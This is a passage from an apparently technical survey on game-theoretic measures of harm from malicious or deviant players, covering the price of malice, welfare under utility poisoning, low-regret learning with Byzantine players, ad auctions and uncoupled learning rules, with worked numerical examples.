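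These cases make it harder to choose a baseline for measuring an outside attack. If the two firms' users already report costs of 2/5, each firm earns 0.0200 per round before any attack. An evaluator who assumed truthful reports would use a baseline of 0.0278 and blame the attacker for a 28 percent loss that the users caused each other by misreporting.

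## Social welfare at equilibrium and the price of malice

Utility loss gives one number for each agent. To judge a whole system, an evaluator has to combine these numbers, and the formula can decide whether an attack counts as harmful at all. The table shows the ten-firm market once play has settled, with the victim's best response displaced by 8 in each direction:

| Per round | No attack | d = −8 | d = +8 |
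|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit of the ten firms | 133.9 | 123.1 | 144.5 |
| Joint profit without the victim | 120.5 | 100.0 | 142.9 |
| Buyers' gain | 669.4 | 681.4 | 657.6 |
| Joint profit plus buyers' gain | 803.3 | 804.4 | 802.1 |
| Profit of the worst-off firm | 13.39 | 11.11 | 1.62 |
| Geometric mean of profits | 13.39 | 11.95 | 12.63 |

### Whose utilities to add, and how

Joint profit depends only on total output. The firms produce 163.6 units at equilibrium, far more than the 90 that would maximise their joint profit, so each extra unit reduces that profit by 7.36. Poisoning with d = −8 raises total output by 1.45 units and therefore lowers joint profit, while d = +8 reduces output by the same amount and raises joint profit.

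Adding the buyers' gain to the firms' total reverses the sign of both changes. At equilibrium an extra unit is worth 1.82 to a buyer and costs 1 to make, so society gains 0.82 from it even though the firms lose. This wider total changes by less than 0.2 percent in either direction, because most of what the firms lose goes to the buyers, and most of what they gain comes from the buyers.

A sum ignores how the firms share the money. An evaluator who cares about this can use the worst-off firm's profit, which falls by 17 percent at d = −8 and by 88 percent at d = +8. The geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten profits, is a compromise between the two. It responds to percentage changes, so one firm's large gains offset widespread losses less easily than in a sum. It falls by 10.7 percent at d = −8 and by 5.6 percent at d = +8, so it ranks the two attacks in the opposite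 order from the worst-off firm's profit. However, it has no sensible value once a firm makes a loss, as all ten do when doubled payoffs make the market swing.

The welfare total also depends on whose gains it includes. At d = −8 the victim earns 9.65 more per round than before the attack. If an outsider poisoned its data, I see no good reason to exclude this gain, because the firm did nothing wrong and the profit is real. If the firm's own owner supplied the false data, as in the games that Kolumbus and Nisan study, the gain is the proceeds of the attack. Counting it then makes the attack look about half as harmful, since the ten firms together lose 10.8 per round while the nine honest ones lose 20.5.

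Excluding the attacker's profit doesn't always change whether joint profit rises or falls. Suppose one of the rivals ordered the attack with d = +8. The joint profit of the other nine firms still rises from 120.5 to 128.6, because eight bystanders gain and only the victim loses.

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, leave out the costs of malicious players for two reasons. A malicious player could otherwise raise the total cost by hurting itself, and the system has no particular reason to care about that player's costs. Neither reason applies to a firm that an attacker has deceived, because the firm doesn't mean harm, so a study of utility poisoning shouldn't leave out the victim's costs by analogy.

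### The welfare plots for the poisoned market

Yao and colleagues plot social welfare, meaning the firms' joint profit, for two versions of the ten-firm market. In the version with equal costs and a displacement of −10, welfare settles at a lower level under attack than without it. The best responses imply a fall from 133.9 to 120.3.

In the other version, the victim makes each unit for 0.5, six firms for 0.6 and three for 0.7, and the displacement is −15. Yao and colleagues report the same pattern. At the exact equilibria, joint profit falls from 146.1 to 128.4, or 12 percent. The attack also moves output to the cheapest producer, so the firms together make 2.7 more units and spend 1.9 less on production. With buyers included, total welfare rises from 873.3 to 879.0.

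The paper describes the fall in welfare as consistent with its theory, but the theorem guarantees only a minimum shift and doesn't determine whether welfare rises or falls. The main text gives a displacement of +10 for its own simulations but doesn't plot welfare for them. At that displacement, joint profit would rise to 145.8.

The plots also look more precise than they are. The shaded band around each welfare curve, which averages 20 runs, extends a tenth of a standard deviation on either side. If that standard deviation measures the spread between runs, the standard error of the average is 0.22 standard deviations, more than twice what the band shows. This doesn't cast doubt on welfare at equilibrium, because the equilibria can be worked out exactly, but it matters when using the curves as evidence about earlier rounds.

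### From the price of anarchy to the price of malice

Selfish players often do badly even without an attacker. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. When the players have utilities instead of costs, it is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

The ten-firm market has only one equilibrium, where the firms' joint profit is 133.9. Their best possible joint profit is 405, so the price of anarchy for the firms alone is 405/133.9, or 3.02. With buyers included, the best possible total welfare is 810, which would require an output of 180, and the price of anarchy is 1.008. Competition therefore greatly reduces the firms' joint profit but barely reduces total welfare.

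Moscibroda and colleagues extend the idea to systems that contain b malicious players. They first define a "price of Byzantine anarchy", where "Byzantine" is the usual term in computer science for a participant that may behave arbitrarily badly:

$$PoB(b) = \max_{I} \frac{\text{cost of the worst equilibrium of } I \text{ with } b \text{ malicious players}}{\text{lowest possible cost of } I}$$

Here I ranges over the instances of the game, such as networks of different shapes, and the cost on top covers only the selfish players. The price of malice compares this with the same system when everyone is merely selfish:

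$$PoM(b) = \frac{PoB(b)}{PoB(0)}$$

A price of malice of 2 means that the worst case with malicious players is twice as bad as the worst case without them. The price of malice is independent of the price of anarchy, and the two need different remedies. Taxes or payments can reduce a high price of anarchy because selfish players respond to incentives. Malicious players don't, so Moscibroda and colleagues conclude that often the only defence is to keep them out or limit their number.

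### Twelve computers and a virus

Their example is a network in which each computer either installs anti-virus software at a cost of 1 or stays unprotected. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. An infected computer loses L. They study large grids, but a ring of twelve computers with L = 4 is small enough to solve by hand.

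A computer in an unprotected group of size k catches the virus with probability k/12, so its expected loss is 4k/12 = k/3. It is happy to stay unprotected in a group of one or two, indifferent in a group of three, and wants protection in anything larger. Three arrangements are useful here, with P for a protected computer, a dot for an unprotected one, and the ends of each row joined:

```
Cheapest arrangement        P . P . P . P . P . P .
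Worst selfish equilibrium   P . . . P . . . P . . .
Worst wary equilibrium      P P P P . . P P P P . .
```

In the first arrangement, six computers have a protection cost of 1 each and the other six have an expected loss of 1/3 each, for a total of 8. No other arrangement has a lower total. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, because removing protection from one computer would put it in a group of three unprotected computers and save it nothing. In the second arrangement, every computer has a cost of 1, either for protection or in expected loss, for a total of 12. No equilibrium can be worse, because installing the software limits any computer's cost to 1. The price of anarchy on this ring is therefore 12/8 = 1.5.

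A malicious computer in this model claims to be protected but isn't. Moscibroda and colleagues consider two kinds of selfish player, beginning with players who don't know that anyone might lie. In the second arrangement, replacing any protected computer with a liar joins two groups of three into a group of seven. The six honest computers in that group each face an expected loss of 7/3, or 14 together. The other five honest computers lose 1 each, which brings the total to 19. This is the worst case for one liar, so the price of malice is 19/12 ≈ 1.58.

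On the large grids, the price of malice for unaware players is of the order of

$$1 + \frac{b^2}{L} + \frac{b^3}{sL}$$

where s is the number of selfish players, as long as b is below L/2 − 1. Beyond that it is of the order of L. Suppose a grid has a million computers and L is 1,000. Ignoring constants, ten liars then raise the cost of the worst equilibrium by a tenth and a hundred liars multiply it by eleven. The damage grows with the square of b because b liars can join b + 1 groups into one. This increases both the number of computers exposed to a single infection and the chance that each of them catches it.

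### How fear can help

The second kind of player knows how many liars there are but not where they are. It is extremely cautious, so it assumes the liars are in the worst places for it and minimises the highest cost it could face. On the ring, it no longer accepts a group of three, because a lying neighbour would make the group four or more.

The third arrangement is the worst that such players can settle on. The liar does most harm next to one of the two unprotected pairs, where it raises each computer's expected loss from 2/3 to 1. The total is then 7 for the honest protected computers, 2 for this pair and 1.33 for the other pair, or 10.33. The worst equilibrium without a liar has a higher total, 12, so the price of malice is 10.33/12, or 0.86. Moscibroda and colleagues call its inverse, here 1.16, the "fear factor". The total is lower with a liar because protection benefits neighbours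 as well as the buyer, so selfish players buy too little of it, and fear leads them to buy more.

Much of the improvement on this small ring, however, arises because the total cost of 12 covers twelve computers and the total of 10.33 covers only eleven. The average cost per counted computer falls from 1 to 0.94, an improvement of 6 percent instead of 14. With three liars on the ring, all nine honest computers install the software at a cost of 1 each. The total is 9 and the price of malice is 0.75, although no computer has a lower cost than in the worst selfish equilibrium. In a large network with few liars, this distortion disappears.

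The paper proves that fear can improve matters by a factor of at most 48/√π, about 27, but this limit is very loose. A cautious player's cost is never more than 1, so fear can't make the worst equilibrium worse than the striped selfish equilibrium, which costs 1 per player. On the same grids, the paper constructs an equilibrium among cautious players that costs at least about half as much per player. When there are few liars, the gain is therefore at most about a factor of two. The proof gives a larger figure because it uses a different estimate of the lowest possible cost in each case, although that cost is the same in both and cancels.

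The result also depends on how cautious the players are. A player that minimised its expected cost would give little weight to one liar among thousands. Moscibroda and colleagues expect that the fear factor would shrink if players knew roughly where the malicious ones were, because players far from any danger would go back to taking risks.

### Rival definitions

Later papers use the same name, or a similar one, for different quantities. *Congestion games with malicious players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) studies traffic in which each driver has a negligible effect. It defines the price of malice as the rate at which the rational drivers' performance deteriorates per unit of malicious traffic. This rate is well suited to small attacks, and it is negative when the rational drivers end up better off, which the paper calls a "windfall of malice". Such a gain doesn't require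 the players to fear an attack. Poisoning the ten-firm market with d = +8 similarly raises joint profit, although no firm suspects an attack.

Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, study how much malicious traffic harms an otherwise perfectly coordinated system. One planner controls a fraction 1 − α of the traffic and tries to minimise its total delay, while a malicious player controls the rest and tries to maximise that delay. The "cost of malice" is the ratio of the planner's total delay at equilibrium to (1 − α) times the lowest possible total delay for all the traffic.

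An example with two roads shows how far the cost of malice differs from the price of malice. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. A planner controlling all the traffic would send half the drivers down each road, for an average of 0.75 hours. A malicious player controlling a fifth of the traffic would send all of that fifth down the second road. The planner's best reply is to split the remaining drivers equally between the roads, which gives them an average of 0.8 hours. The cost of malice is the ratio of the two averages, 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07.

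If the other drivers are selfish instead, they all take the second road whether or not anyone is malicious, so the journey takes an hour in both cases. The price of malice is exactly 1 and the rate of deterioration is zero, because the selfish drivers already cause the full delay by themselves.

For parallel roads whose delays rise linearly, Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that the cost of malice is at most 1 + α/2. In the proof, the planner scales down the best plan for everyone, and the malicious player can't then raise the cost beyond this limit. They also prove that one of the malicious player's best strategies is to route its traffic exactly as selfish drivers would, so malice is no worse than selfishness on these roads. It can be much worse in more complicated networks. If an extra route runs through each of the parallel roads in turn, the malicious player can slow everyone down by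 sending all its traffic along that route, and the cost of malice grows with the number of roads.

Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, keeps the ratio of Moscibroda and colleagues but changes what players know. There are finitely many players, and each is malicious with a known probability. The game is Bayesian because the other players know this probability but not the outcome. Gairing defines social cost as the average delay of the selfish players, weighted by their chance of being selfish, so it doesn't fall merely because fewer players are selfish. On the ring, averaging would raise the price of malice from 1.58 to 1.73 for unaware players and from 0.86 to 0.94 for cautious players.

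Gairing also proves that malicious types can lower the cost of the worst equilibrium. Deciding whether one of these games has an equilibrium without randomised choices is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Including randomised equilibria can make the price of malice insensitive to damage. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, each with a delay equal to the number of drivers on it, and each driver is malicious with probability 0.1. If selfish drivers keep to separate roads and a malicious driver takes the road the other driver would use if selfish, a selfish driver's expected delay rises from 1 to 1.1. In another equilibrium, both drivers pick a road at random, and the expected delay is 1.5 with or without malice. No equilibrium is worse, since a driver can always choose the road the other is less likely to take. The ratio of worst equilibria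 is therefore 1, even though malice would make selfish drivers who had learned to avoid each other 10 percent worse off.

### When the network itself responds

Players may also choose their connections, in which case the attack they expect affects the network they form. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025), in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, study agents that can buy links to others and can also buy immunity, knowing how an attacker will select its target. The attacker then infects one agent, and the infection spreads along links between agents without immunity, destroying every agent it reaches. Each survivor's utility is the number of agents still connected to it, including itself, minus what it spent.

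Doubez and colleagues prove that an attacker that selects its target to minimise welfare does surprisingly little harm. If links and immunity each cost more than 1, every equilibrium with at least one link and one immune agent has a welfare of n² minus an amount that grows only in proportion to n, the number of agents. The best guarantee for connected networks without any attacker has the same form. With a specially designed attacker, however, some equilibria have a welfare that is only proportional to n.

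In one example, each link costs 6, and so does immunity. Nine agents form a connected group with eight links and one immune member, and the rest are isolated. The attacker destroys one of the isolated agents at random. Total welfare is n + 17, or 1,017 for a thousand agents. If the thousand agents instead formed a star with 999 links and one immune agent at the centre, and the attacker destroyed a single outer agent, welfare would be about 992,000.

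An isolated agent could link to the group of nine for 6 and be connected to ten agents, itself included, instead of one. It would do so unless the link made an attack on it likely. The tailored attacker chooses targets by a rule that makes linking not worthwhile. The attacker that minimises welfare after the network has formed gives agents no such reason to stay isolated, so they build a large network that loses one member. The greatest damage therefore comes from connections that agents never make, and comparing the same network before and after the attack would miss it. The result establishes only that such an equilibrium exists, and it is fairly delicate. Doubez and colleagues don't show that agents who learn over time would end up in the bad equilibrium, and they leave open which kinds of attacker make one possible.

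Someone who can plan the network may be able to avoid a bad equilibrium. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) shows, in a model that combines network design with defence, that careful design can remove all the losses from letting nodes choose their own protection, even if some nodes are malicious.

### What the ratios leave out

The ratio of profit before an attack to profit after it does not measure the absolute loss. With a displacement of −10, the firms' joint profit in the ten-firm market falls by 13.6 per round, and the ratio is 1.11. In a market of a hundred firms, the same attack costs them only 1.7 per round in total, but the ratio is 1.12, because competition among so many firms keeps their joint profit before the attack to just 15.9. The ratio therefore makes the attack on the larger market look slightly worse, even though the loss is nearly eight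 times smaller.

Ratios also depend on which outcome counts as zero welfare. Doubez and colleagues point out that the n² in their results comes from counting each reachable agent as a benefit. Earlier work guaranteed a welfare of n² minus an amount of the order of n^(5/3). For a thousand agents, ignoring constants, the older bound allows a shortfall of 100,000 and the new one allows 1,000. Both look small as shares of a welfare of one million, at 10 percent and 0.1 percent. If each unreachable agent were counted as a loss instead, the n² would vanish and the older guarantee would be a hundred times weaker than the new one.

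A ratio also doesn't show how the harm is spread. On the ring with one liar, the total loss rises because six computers each lose 2.33 instead of 1, while the losses of the other five honest computers don't change. An attack that moves profit from one firm to another without changing the total has a ratio of 1, however much the first firm loses.

The most serious gap, for learning agents, is that both prices describe the worst equilibrium without asking whether anyone would reach it. In a strongly monotone game this doesn't matter, since there is only one. On the ring it matters a great deal. Suppose the twelve computers start unprotected and take turns around the ring, each changing its choice only if it strictly gains. After two rounds they settle at an equilibrium with a total cost of 10. A liar in the worst place then does the following damage, compared with the other equilibria:

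| Starting point | Cost without a liar | Cost with a liar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest equilibrium | 8 | 8.33 | 1.04 |
| Equilibrium reached by taking turns | 10 | 14.67 | 1.47 |
| Worst equilibrium | 12 | 19 | 1.58 |

The price of malice is the last figure, and it would greatly overstate the damage to computers that had learned to protect every second machine. It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the players reach an equilibrium. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that two malicious players who keep changing their claims can prevent unaware players from doing so, whatever the shape of the network. The ratio then can't be calculated because there is no equilibrium cost, as in the congestion games where learning ends in cycles or chaos.

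## Social welfare while agents learn beside a deviant player

Even when agents never reach an equilibrium, one can still average what they earn over the rounds they play:

$$\bar{W}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W(a^{(t)})$$

This time-averaged welfare hides swings, which is why Piliouras and colleagues object to evaluating learning by time averages.

### Low regret in place of equilibrium

An average becomes a guarantee only with some assumption about how agents play. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, assume only that each agent's regret per round shrinks to zero. They then ask how bad average welfare can be over all play of this kind. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the resulting ratio as

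$$PoTA = \frac{OPT}{\min \bar{W}(T)}$$

where OPT is the highest possible welfare in one round and the minimum covers every low-regret sequence of play. Agents at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so the price of total anarchy is never below the price of anarchy.

In the ten-firm market the two are equal. Compare each firm's actual profit with what it would have earned by always producing its equilibrium output of 16.36, and add up the differences. The result is

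$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \text{Reg}_i(T) \;\ge\; 0.05 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(X^{(t)} - 163.6\right)^2$$

where X^(t) is total output in round t. If all ten firms have low regret, total output must therefore stay close to 163.6 in nearly every round, even if individual outputs keep changing. Joint profit then averages 133.9, as at equilibrium, and both ratios are 3.02.

Blum and colleagues prove that the ratios also match in several broad classes of games. One exception is a game in which players send jobs to n identical servers and social welfare is measured by the load on the busiest server. The price of anarchy in this game grows as log n/log log n, while the price of total anarchy grows at least as fast as √n. For ten thousand servers, ignoring constants, these are about 4 and at least 100.

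Holding learners to a stricter benchmark doesn't necessarily improve the welfare guarantee. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents that do as well as a benchmark that can occasionally change its action. If the game stays the same, their worst-case welfare ratio is the same as for ordinary low-regret play.

### When some players do anything at all

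Regret is a property of one agent's play, so it still makes sense when other players behave arbitrarily, whereas an equilibrium requires everyone to take part. Blum and colleagues use this to prove guarantees that hold with any number of Byzantine players.

The main example is a class called valid games. In one such game, cable companies choose which towns to serve, and the companies in a town share its value equally. Welfare is the total value of the towns served, and OPT is the most welfare the learning companies could achieve by themselves. If other companies join and behave arbitrarily, average welfare is still at least OPT/2 in the long run.

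If the companies leave some valuable towns unserved, then some learner would have served those towns in the best plan and could have had their full value to itself. Since its regret is low, it must already be earning at least that much elsewhere. The value the learners miss is therefore no more than the value the companies already earn, so welfare is at least half of OPT.

But the guarantee covers the total welfare of all players, including the Byzantine ones. If there is only one town, worth 10, a single learner there earns 10. If nine Byzantine companies join it, total welfare is still 10, but the learner's earnings fall to 1.

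A stronger guarantee holds in a game where k sellers choose where to put their stands and n tourists each buy from the first stand they meet. Blum and colleagues prove that every low-regret seller gets an average of at least n/(2k − 2) customers, whatever the others do. With ten sellers and 100 tourists, that is 5.6 customers, compared with 10 if the sellers shared the tourists equally. Without this seller, the other nine would serve an average of 11.1 tourists each, and the seller can expect at least half of that by copying the location of one of them at random.

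Low regret doesn't provide such protection in every game. Blum and colleagues note that in some games, added Byzantine players can make welfare and the learners' own utilities arbitrarily bad. They can do great harm in the ten-firm market. If one firm always produces 50, the others settle at 13 each. Joint profit falls from 133.9 to 108.6, and residual welfare, which leaves out the deviant's profit, falls from 120.5 to 76.1. If four firms always produce 50, the price is zero and the other six do best by shutting down.

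### Auctions with bidders who do not overbid

Search engines sell advertising positions in a generalised second-price (GSP) auction. Higher bidders get better positions, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. Lucier and Paes Leme (2010), in *Improved Social Welfare Bounds for GSP at Equilibrium*, measure welfare as the value of all clicks to the advertisers who receive them. Payments don't affect welfare because they only move money to the search engine.

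Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the lower one 50. One advertiser learns and values a click at 2. Another values a click at 1 and stubbornly bids 1 in every round. The learner could get a value of 200 from the top position if it were alone. The guarantee for this auction rests on these steps:

1. To win the top position, the learner would have to beat a bid of 1, which would leave it a profit of 100 × (2 − 1) = 100.
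2. Its regret is low, so it must already earn about 100. It can do this by bidding nothing and taking the 50 lower clicks free, which are worth 100 to it. It then misses 100 of the 200 it could have had.
3. The value it misses is no more than the rival's bid for the top position, 100 clicks at 1 each.
4. The rival doesn't bid more than a click is worth to it, so the top position produces at least 100 in value for the rival. Total welfare is 200.

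With more learners, the same comparison holds for each of them. What a learner obtains, plus the bid it would have to beat at its ideal position, is at least the value it would have had there. Summed over the learners, what they obtain is at most the total welfare, and so is the sum of these bids. Welfare would therefore be at least half of the learners' optimum.

That calculation assumes that rival bids stay the same. If they vary, a learner can't choose one fixed bid that only just beats each of them, and Lucier and Paes Leme show that the guarantee shrinks by a further factor of 1 − 1/e:

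$$\bar{W} \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) OPT_N \approx 0.316\, OPT_N$$

Here N is the set of learners, and OPT_N is the most value they could obtain if they had all the positions to themselves. The bound holds in the long run, for any number of arbitrary bidders who don't overbid. As in the cable example, it applies to total welfare, not to the learners' share. In the two-position auction, total welfare is 200, but the stubborn bidder gets half of it.

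*Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) lowers the ratio from 3.164 to 2.927, which raises the guaranteed share from 32 to 34 percent. If every bidder learns and values are fixed, the ratio is 2.310 and the share is 43 percent.

Overbidding breaks the fourth step, because a high bid no longer shows that the winner values the clicks. Two bidders who place no value on clicks could bid 2.01 each and take both positions. The learner would have no regret, since winning would cost more than it was worth, and welfare would be zero. This would cost the two bidders at most 301 per round. Lucier and Paes Leme describe their irrational bidders as novices rather than true adversaries, and I think that is right. The theorem covers faulty or inexperienced bidders, but not an attacker willing to pay to do damage.

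Lucier (2009), in *Beyond Equilibria*, proves a similar result for auctions in which bidders want bundles of objects. If the auctioneer's method finds at least 1/c of the best total value when bidders are truthful, average welfare is at least 1/(c + 1) of the learners' optimum, again even when other bidders act arbitrarily, as long as they don't overbid. The method must meet some conditions, including that a bidder's outcome depends only on the bidders who would have won if that bidder were absent.

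Otherwise, welfare can be far below its maximum. Suppose an auctioneer can sell either one bundle or fifty single objects, and picks whichever attracts the higher total bid. One bidder values the bundle at 1, and fifty others each value a different object at 0.99. If the fifty all bid zero, none of them can win by raising its own bid, so none has regret. The bundle is sold and welfare is 1, whereas selling the single objects would have given 49.5.

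### A rule that finds the best outcome

These bounds hold for the worst low-regret play. An evaluator who knows the agents' learning rule can get a more exact answer from the long-run frequency of each outcome. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) does this for a version of the anti-virus game in which computers imitate better-off neighbours. The long-run average cost can be significantly higher than the price of anarchy suggests, because the agents are away from equilibrium much of the time.

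Shah and Marden study a rule from earlier work that is designed to maximise welfare. It is "completely uncoupled", which means that each player uses only its own past actions and utilities. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each player remembers a baseline action and the utility it brought, and is either content or discontent:

- A content player repeats its baseline action, except that with a tiny probability ε^c it tries another.
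- If its action or utility differs from the baseline, it accepts the new pair as its baseline with probability ε^(b(1−u)), where u is the new utility. Otherwise it becomes discontent.
- A discontent player chooses at random, and becomes content with the result with the same probability ε^(b(1−u)).

Here ε is a small number, b is between 0 and 1, and c is at least the number of players N. High utilities are easier to accept than low ones. The probability that all players accept a given outcome a in the same round is

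$$\varepsilon^{\,b\sum_i (1 - U_i(a))} = \varepsilon^{\,b(N - W(a))}$$

so the outcome with the highest welfare is the easiest for the group to settle on. As ε shrinks towards zero, its advantage over all others grows without limit. If everyone follows the rule, long-run play is almost always at a welfare-maximising outcome.

The proof requires the game to be "interdependent", meaning that whatever the current actions, any group of players can change the utility of somebody outside the group. Discontent can then spread. A discontent player who keeps changing its action alters another player's utility and makes that player discontent too, until everyone is searching again.

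In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 0.5 each and two defectors earn 0.2 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 0.8 and the cooperator earns 0. Mutual cooperation has the highest welfare, 1.0, so the rule finds it even though each player would gain by defecting.

The guarantee may take effect far too slowly to matter. By a rough calculation with b = 1 and c = 2, the players cooperate a little over half the time at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.000001 they cooperate about 89 percent of the time, but each content player then experiments only once in a trillion rounds.

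### One stubborn or random player

If player 1 always cooperates, player 2 learns to defect, because defecting gives it a utility of 0.8 and cooperating gives it 0.5. Long-run welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.8, even though player 1 takes the action that the best outcome requires. Residual welfare, which here is player 2's utility, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so this deviant does harm by the first measure but not by the second.

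They agree in Shah and Marden's three-player game. Each player chooses A or B. When player 3 chooses B, the utilities of players 1, 2 and 3 are:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

The top-right outcome has the highest welfare in the game, 1.0, but player 1 gets nothing there. Player 1 would rather choose B, which gives it 0.1 whatever player 2 does. When everyone follows the rule, player 2 can still influence player 1 through player 3, because player 1's utility depends on player 2 when player 3 chooses A.

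If player 3 always chooses B, that link is gone. Player 1 learns to choose B, and player 2 then does best by choosing B as well. Player 3's action is again part of the best outcome, but player 3 itself loses utility.

A player that acts at random does a different kind of damage. The others' utilities keep changing for no reason they can control, so they remain discontent and the group visits every outcome equally often. From the utilities of all eight outcomes, the long-run averages are:

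| Player 3 | Welfare | Residual welfare | Do the others settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Always chooses B | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Chooses at random | 0.26 | 0.21 | No |

The random player disrupts convergence more than the stubborn player does, but both welfare measures are slightly higher with the random player. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that a rule of the same type still finds the welfare-maximising outcome even when independent random disturbances affect the payoffs, provided that every player follows the rule.

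### Why no uncoupled rule can fix this

Shah and Marden then prove that these failures are not peculiar to one rule. Their theorem considers any learning rule that meets these conditions:

- Each player uses only its own past actions and utilities.
- Every player except one follows the rule.
- The rule has to work in every interdependent game with finitely many actions.
- With a stubborn deviant, the others must reach only outcomes that maximise residual welfare, given the deviant's action. Alternatively, they must reach only outcomes that maximise total welfare, if the deviant's action is part of such an outcome.

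No such rule exists. Shah and Marden prove this by changing one entry in the three-player game, so that player 2 earns 0 instead of 0.9 at the top right of the table. With player 3 fixed at B, the best outcomes require player 1 to choose A in the original game and B in the altered one. But player 1 earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games, so it can't tell which game it is playing. Any rule must therefore lead it to the same action in both games and fail in one of them.

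The theorem also covers a random deviant, but that part is true almost by definition. A player who picks at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only half the time, so no rule the other player follows can keep the pair at mutual cooperation.

### A deviant that pursues its own utility

A self-interested player can do better than repeat one action. If player j uses its own value b_j while everyone else uses b, the group ends up maximising

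$$\sum_{i \neq j} U_i + \frac{b_j}{b}\, U_j$$

A higher b_j makes a player harder to satisfy. With ε = 0.01, a player with b = 0.5 is about twice as likely to accept a utility of 0.8 as a utility of 0.5, and a player with b = 1 is about four times as likely. The group therefore searches longer before the demanding player receives a utility it accepts.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player 2 uses 0.5 and player 1 uses 1, so player 1's utility counts double. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, but player 1 defecting alone scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, with player 1 getting 0.8 and player 2 getting nothing. Defecting alone scores higher than mutual cooperation whenever player 1's utility has a weight above 1.67 relative to player 2's.

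If the others already use b = 1, player 1 cannot use a higher value, so Shah and Marden give it a different rule, under which it sometimes becomes discontent even though nothing has changed. In their example, with ε = 0.01, this happens in about a third of rounds at mutual cooperation but only about once in 840 rounds when player 1 is defecting alone. They prove that such a deviant always gets its favourite outcome in the long run, regardless of the effect on welfare.

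Their last theorem shows that this weakness is also general. It covers any uncoupled rule that finds the best outcome in every interdependent game when all players follow it. Player 1 can follow the rule but replace its utilities of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The rule then maximises the sum of player 2's true utility and player 1's false one. This sum is 0.52 when both players cooperate and 0.9 when only player 1 defects, so the rule leads to the second outcome. Player 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so no such rule can make every player want to follow it.

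The deviant in this proof poisons its own utility, much like the users in Kolumbus and Nisan's games. An outside attacker who showed player 1 the same false numbers would get the same result. Player 1 would gain 0.3, player 2 would lose 0.5, and the attacker would have to falsify the numbers by 0.1 per round for as long as the outcome lasted.

### Why the auction guarantees survive

The auction bounds are consistent with Shah and Marden's impossibility theorem. The bounds guarantee a share of the learners' optimum in particular auctions, and they don't restrict what a learner may observe. The theorem rules out guaranteeing the exact optimum in every interdependent game when players see only their own actions and utilities.

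I think the class of games matters most. Information can't be the whole explanation, because some algorithms achieve low regret using only a player's own payoffs. A more modest target would also be out of reach in general games. Suppose player 1 had a hundred actions and only one of them gave player 2 its payoff of 0.9. If player 3 were stubborn, player 1's observations would not depend on which action that was. So for any rule player 1 followed, there would be a version of the game in which it chose the right action in at most one percent of rounds.

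In an auction without overbidding, a learner can lose a valuable position only to another bidder who also values it, so that bidder's gain limits the loss. The three-player game has no such limit, because player 1 gains only 0.1 by choosing B but lowers player 2's payoff by up to 0.8. Both players have no regret at the bad outcome, so low regret guarantees very little in this game. If every 0.1 in the game were 0.001, welfare would fall from 0.901 to 0.002.

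The robust guarantees also start from a lower level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays more, so a low-regret player 2 defects in nearly every round. Each cell gives long-run welfare first and player 2's own utility second:

| Player 1 | Player 2 follows the welfare-maximising rule | Player 2 has low regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learns in the same way as player 2 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
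| Always cooperates | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Always defects | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Chooses at random | 0.75 and 0.38 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Pursues its own utility | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.2 |

Total welfare under the fragile rule is at least as high in every row. A deviant can reduce welfare by more under that rule only because there is more welfare to lose. The rule looks worse when judged by Player 2's own utility, since a self-interested opponent can keep a player who follows it at zero utility, while a player with low regret earns at least 0.2 per round in the long run against any opponent.

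## What experiments on multi-agent reinforcement learning report

In the market, an agent's action is a single number. Most current experiments use agents controlled by neural networks and trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to more reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns everything it observes into an action. In one of the simulated StarCraft battles that Andam and colleagues use, 27 agents each observe 285 numbers at every step. Nobody knows how to compute the equilibria of a game this large, so there is no known equilibrium from which to measure a shift.

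Experimenters report what they can count, such as reward per episode (one run of the task from start to finish), games won, tasks completed, steps taken and safety limits broken. They rely on these counts because comparing the networks' weights doesn't help and exploitability is hard to measure. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes many of its weights but none of its actions. Measuring exploitability requires each agent's best response, which researchers can only look for by training another network. If that training goes badly, the exploitability figure comes out too low.

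### Attacks during training

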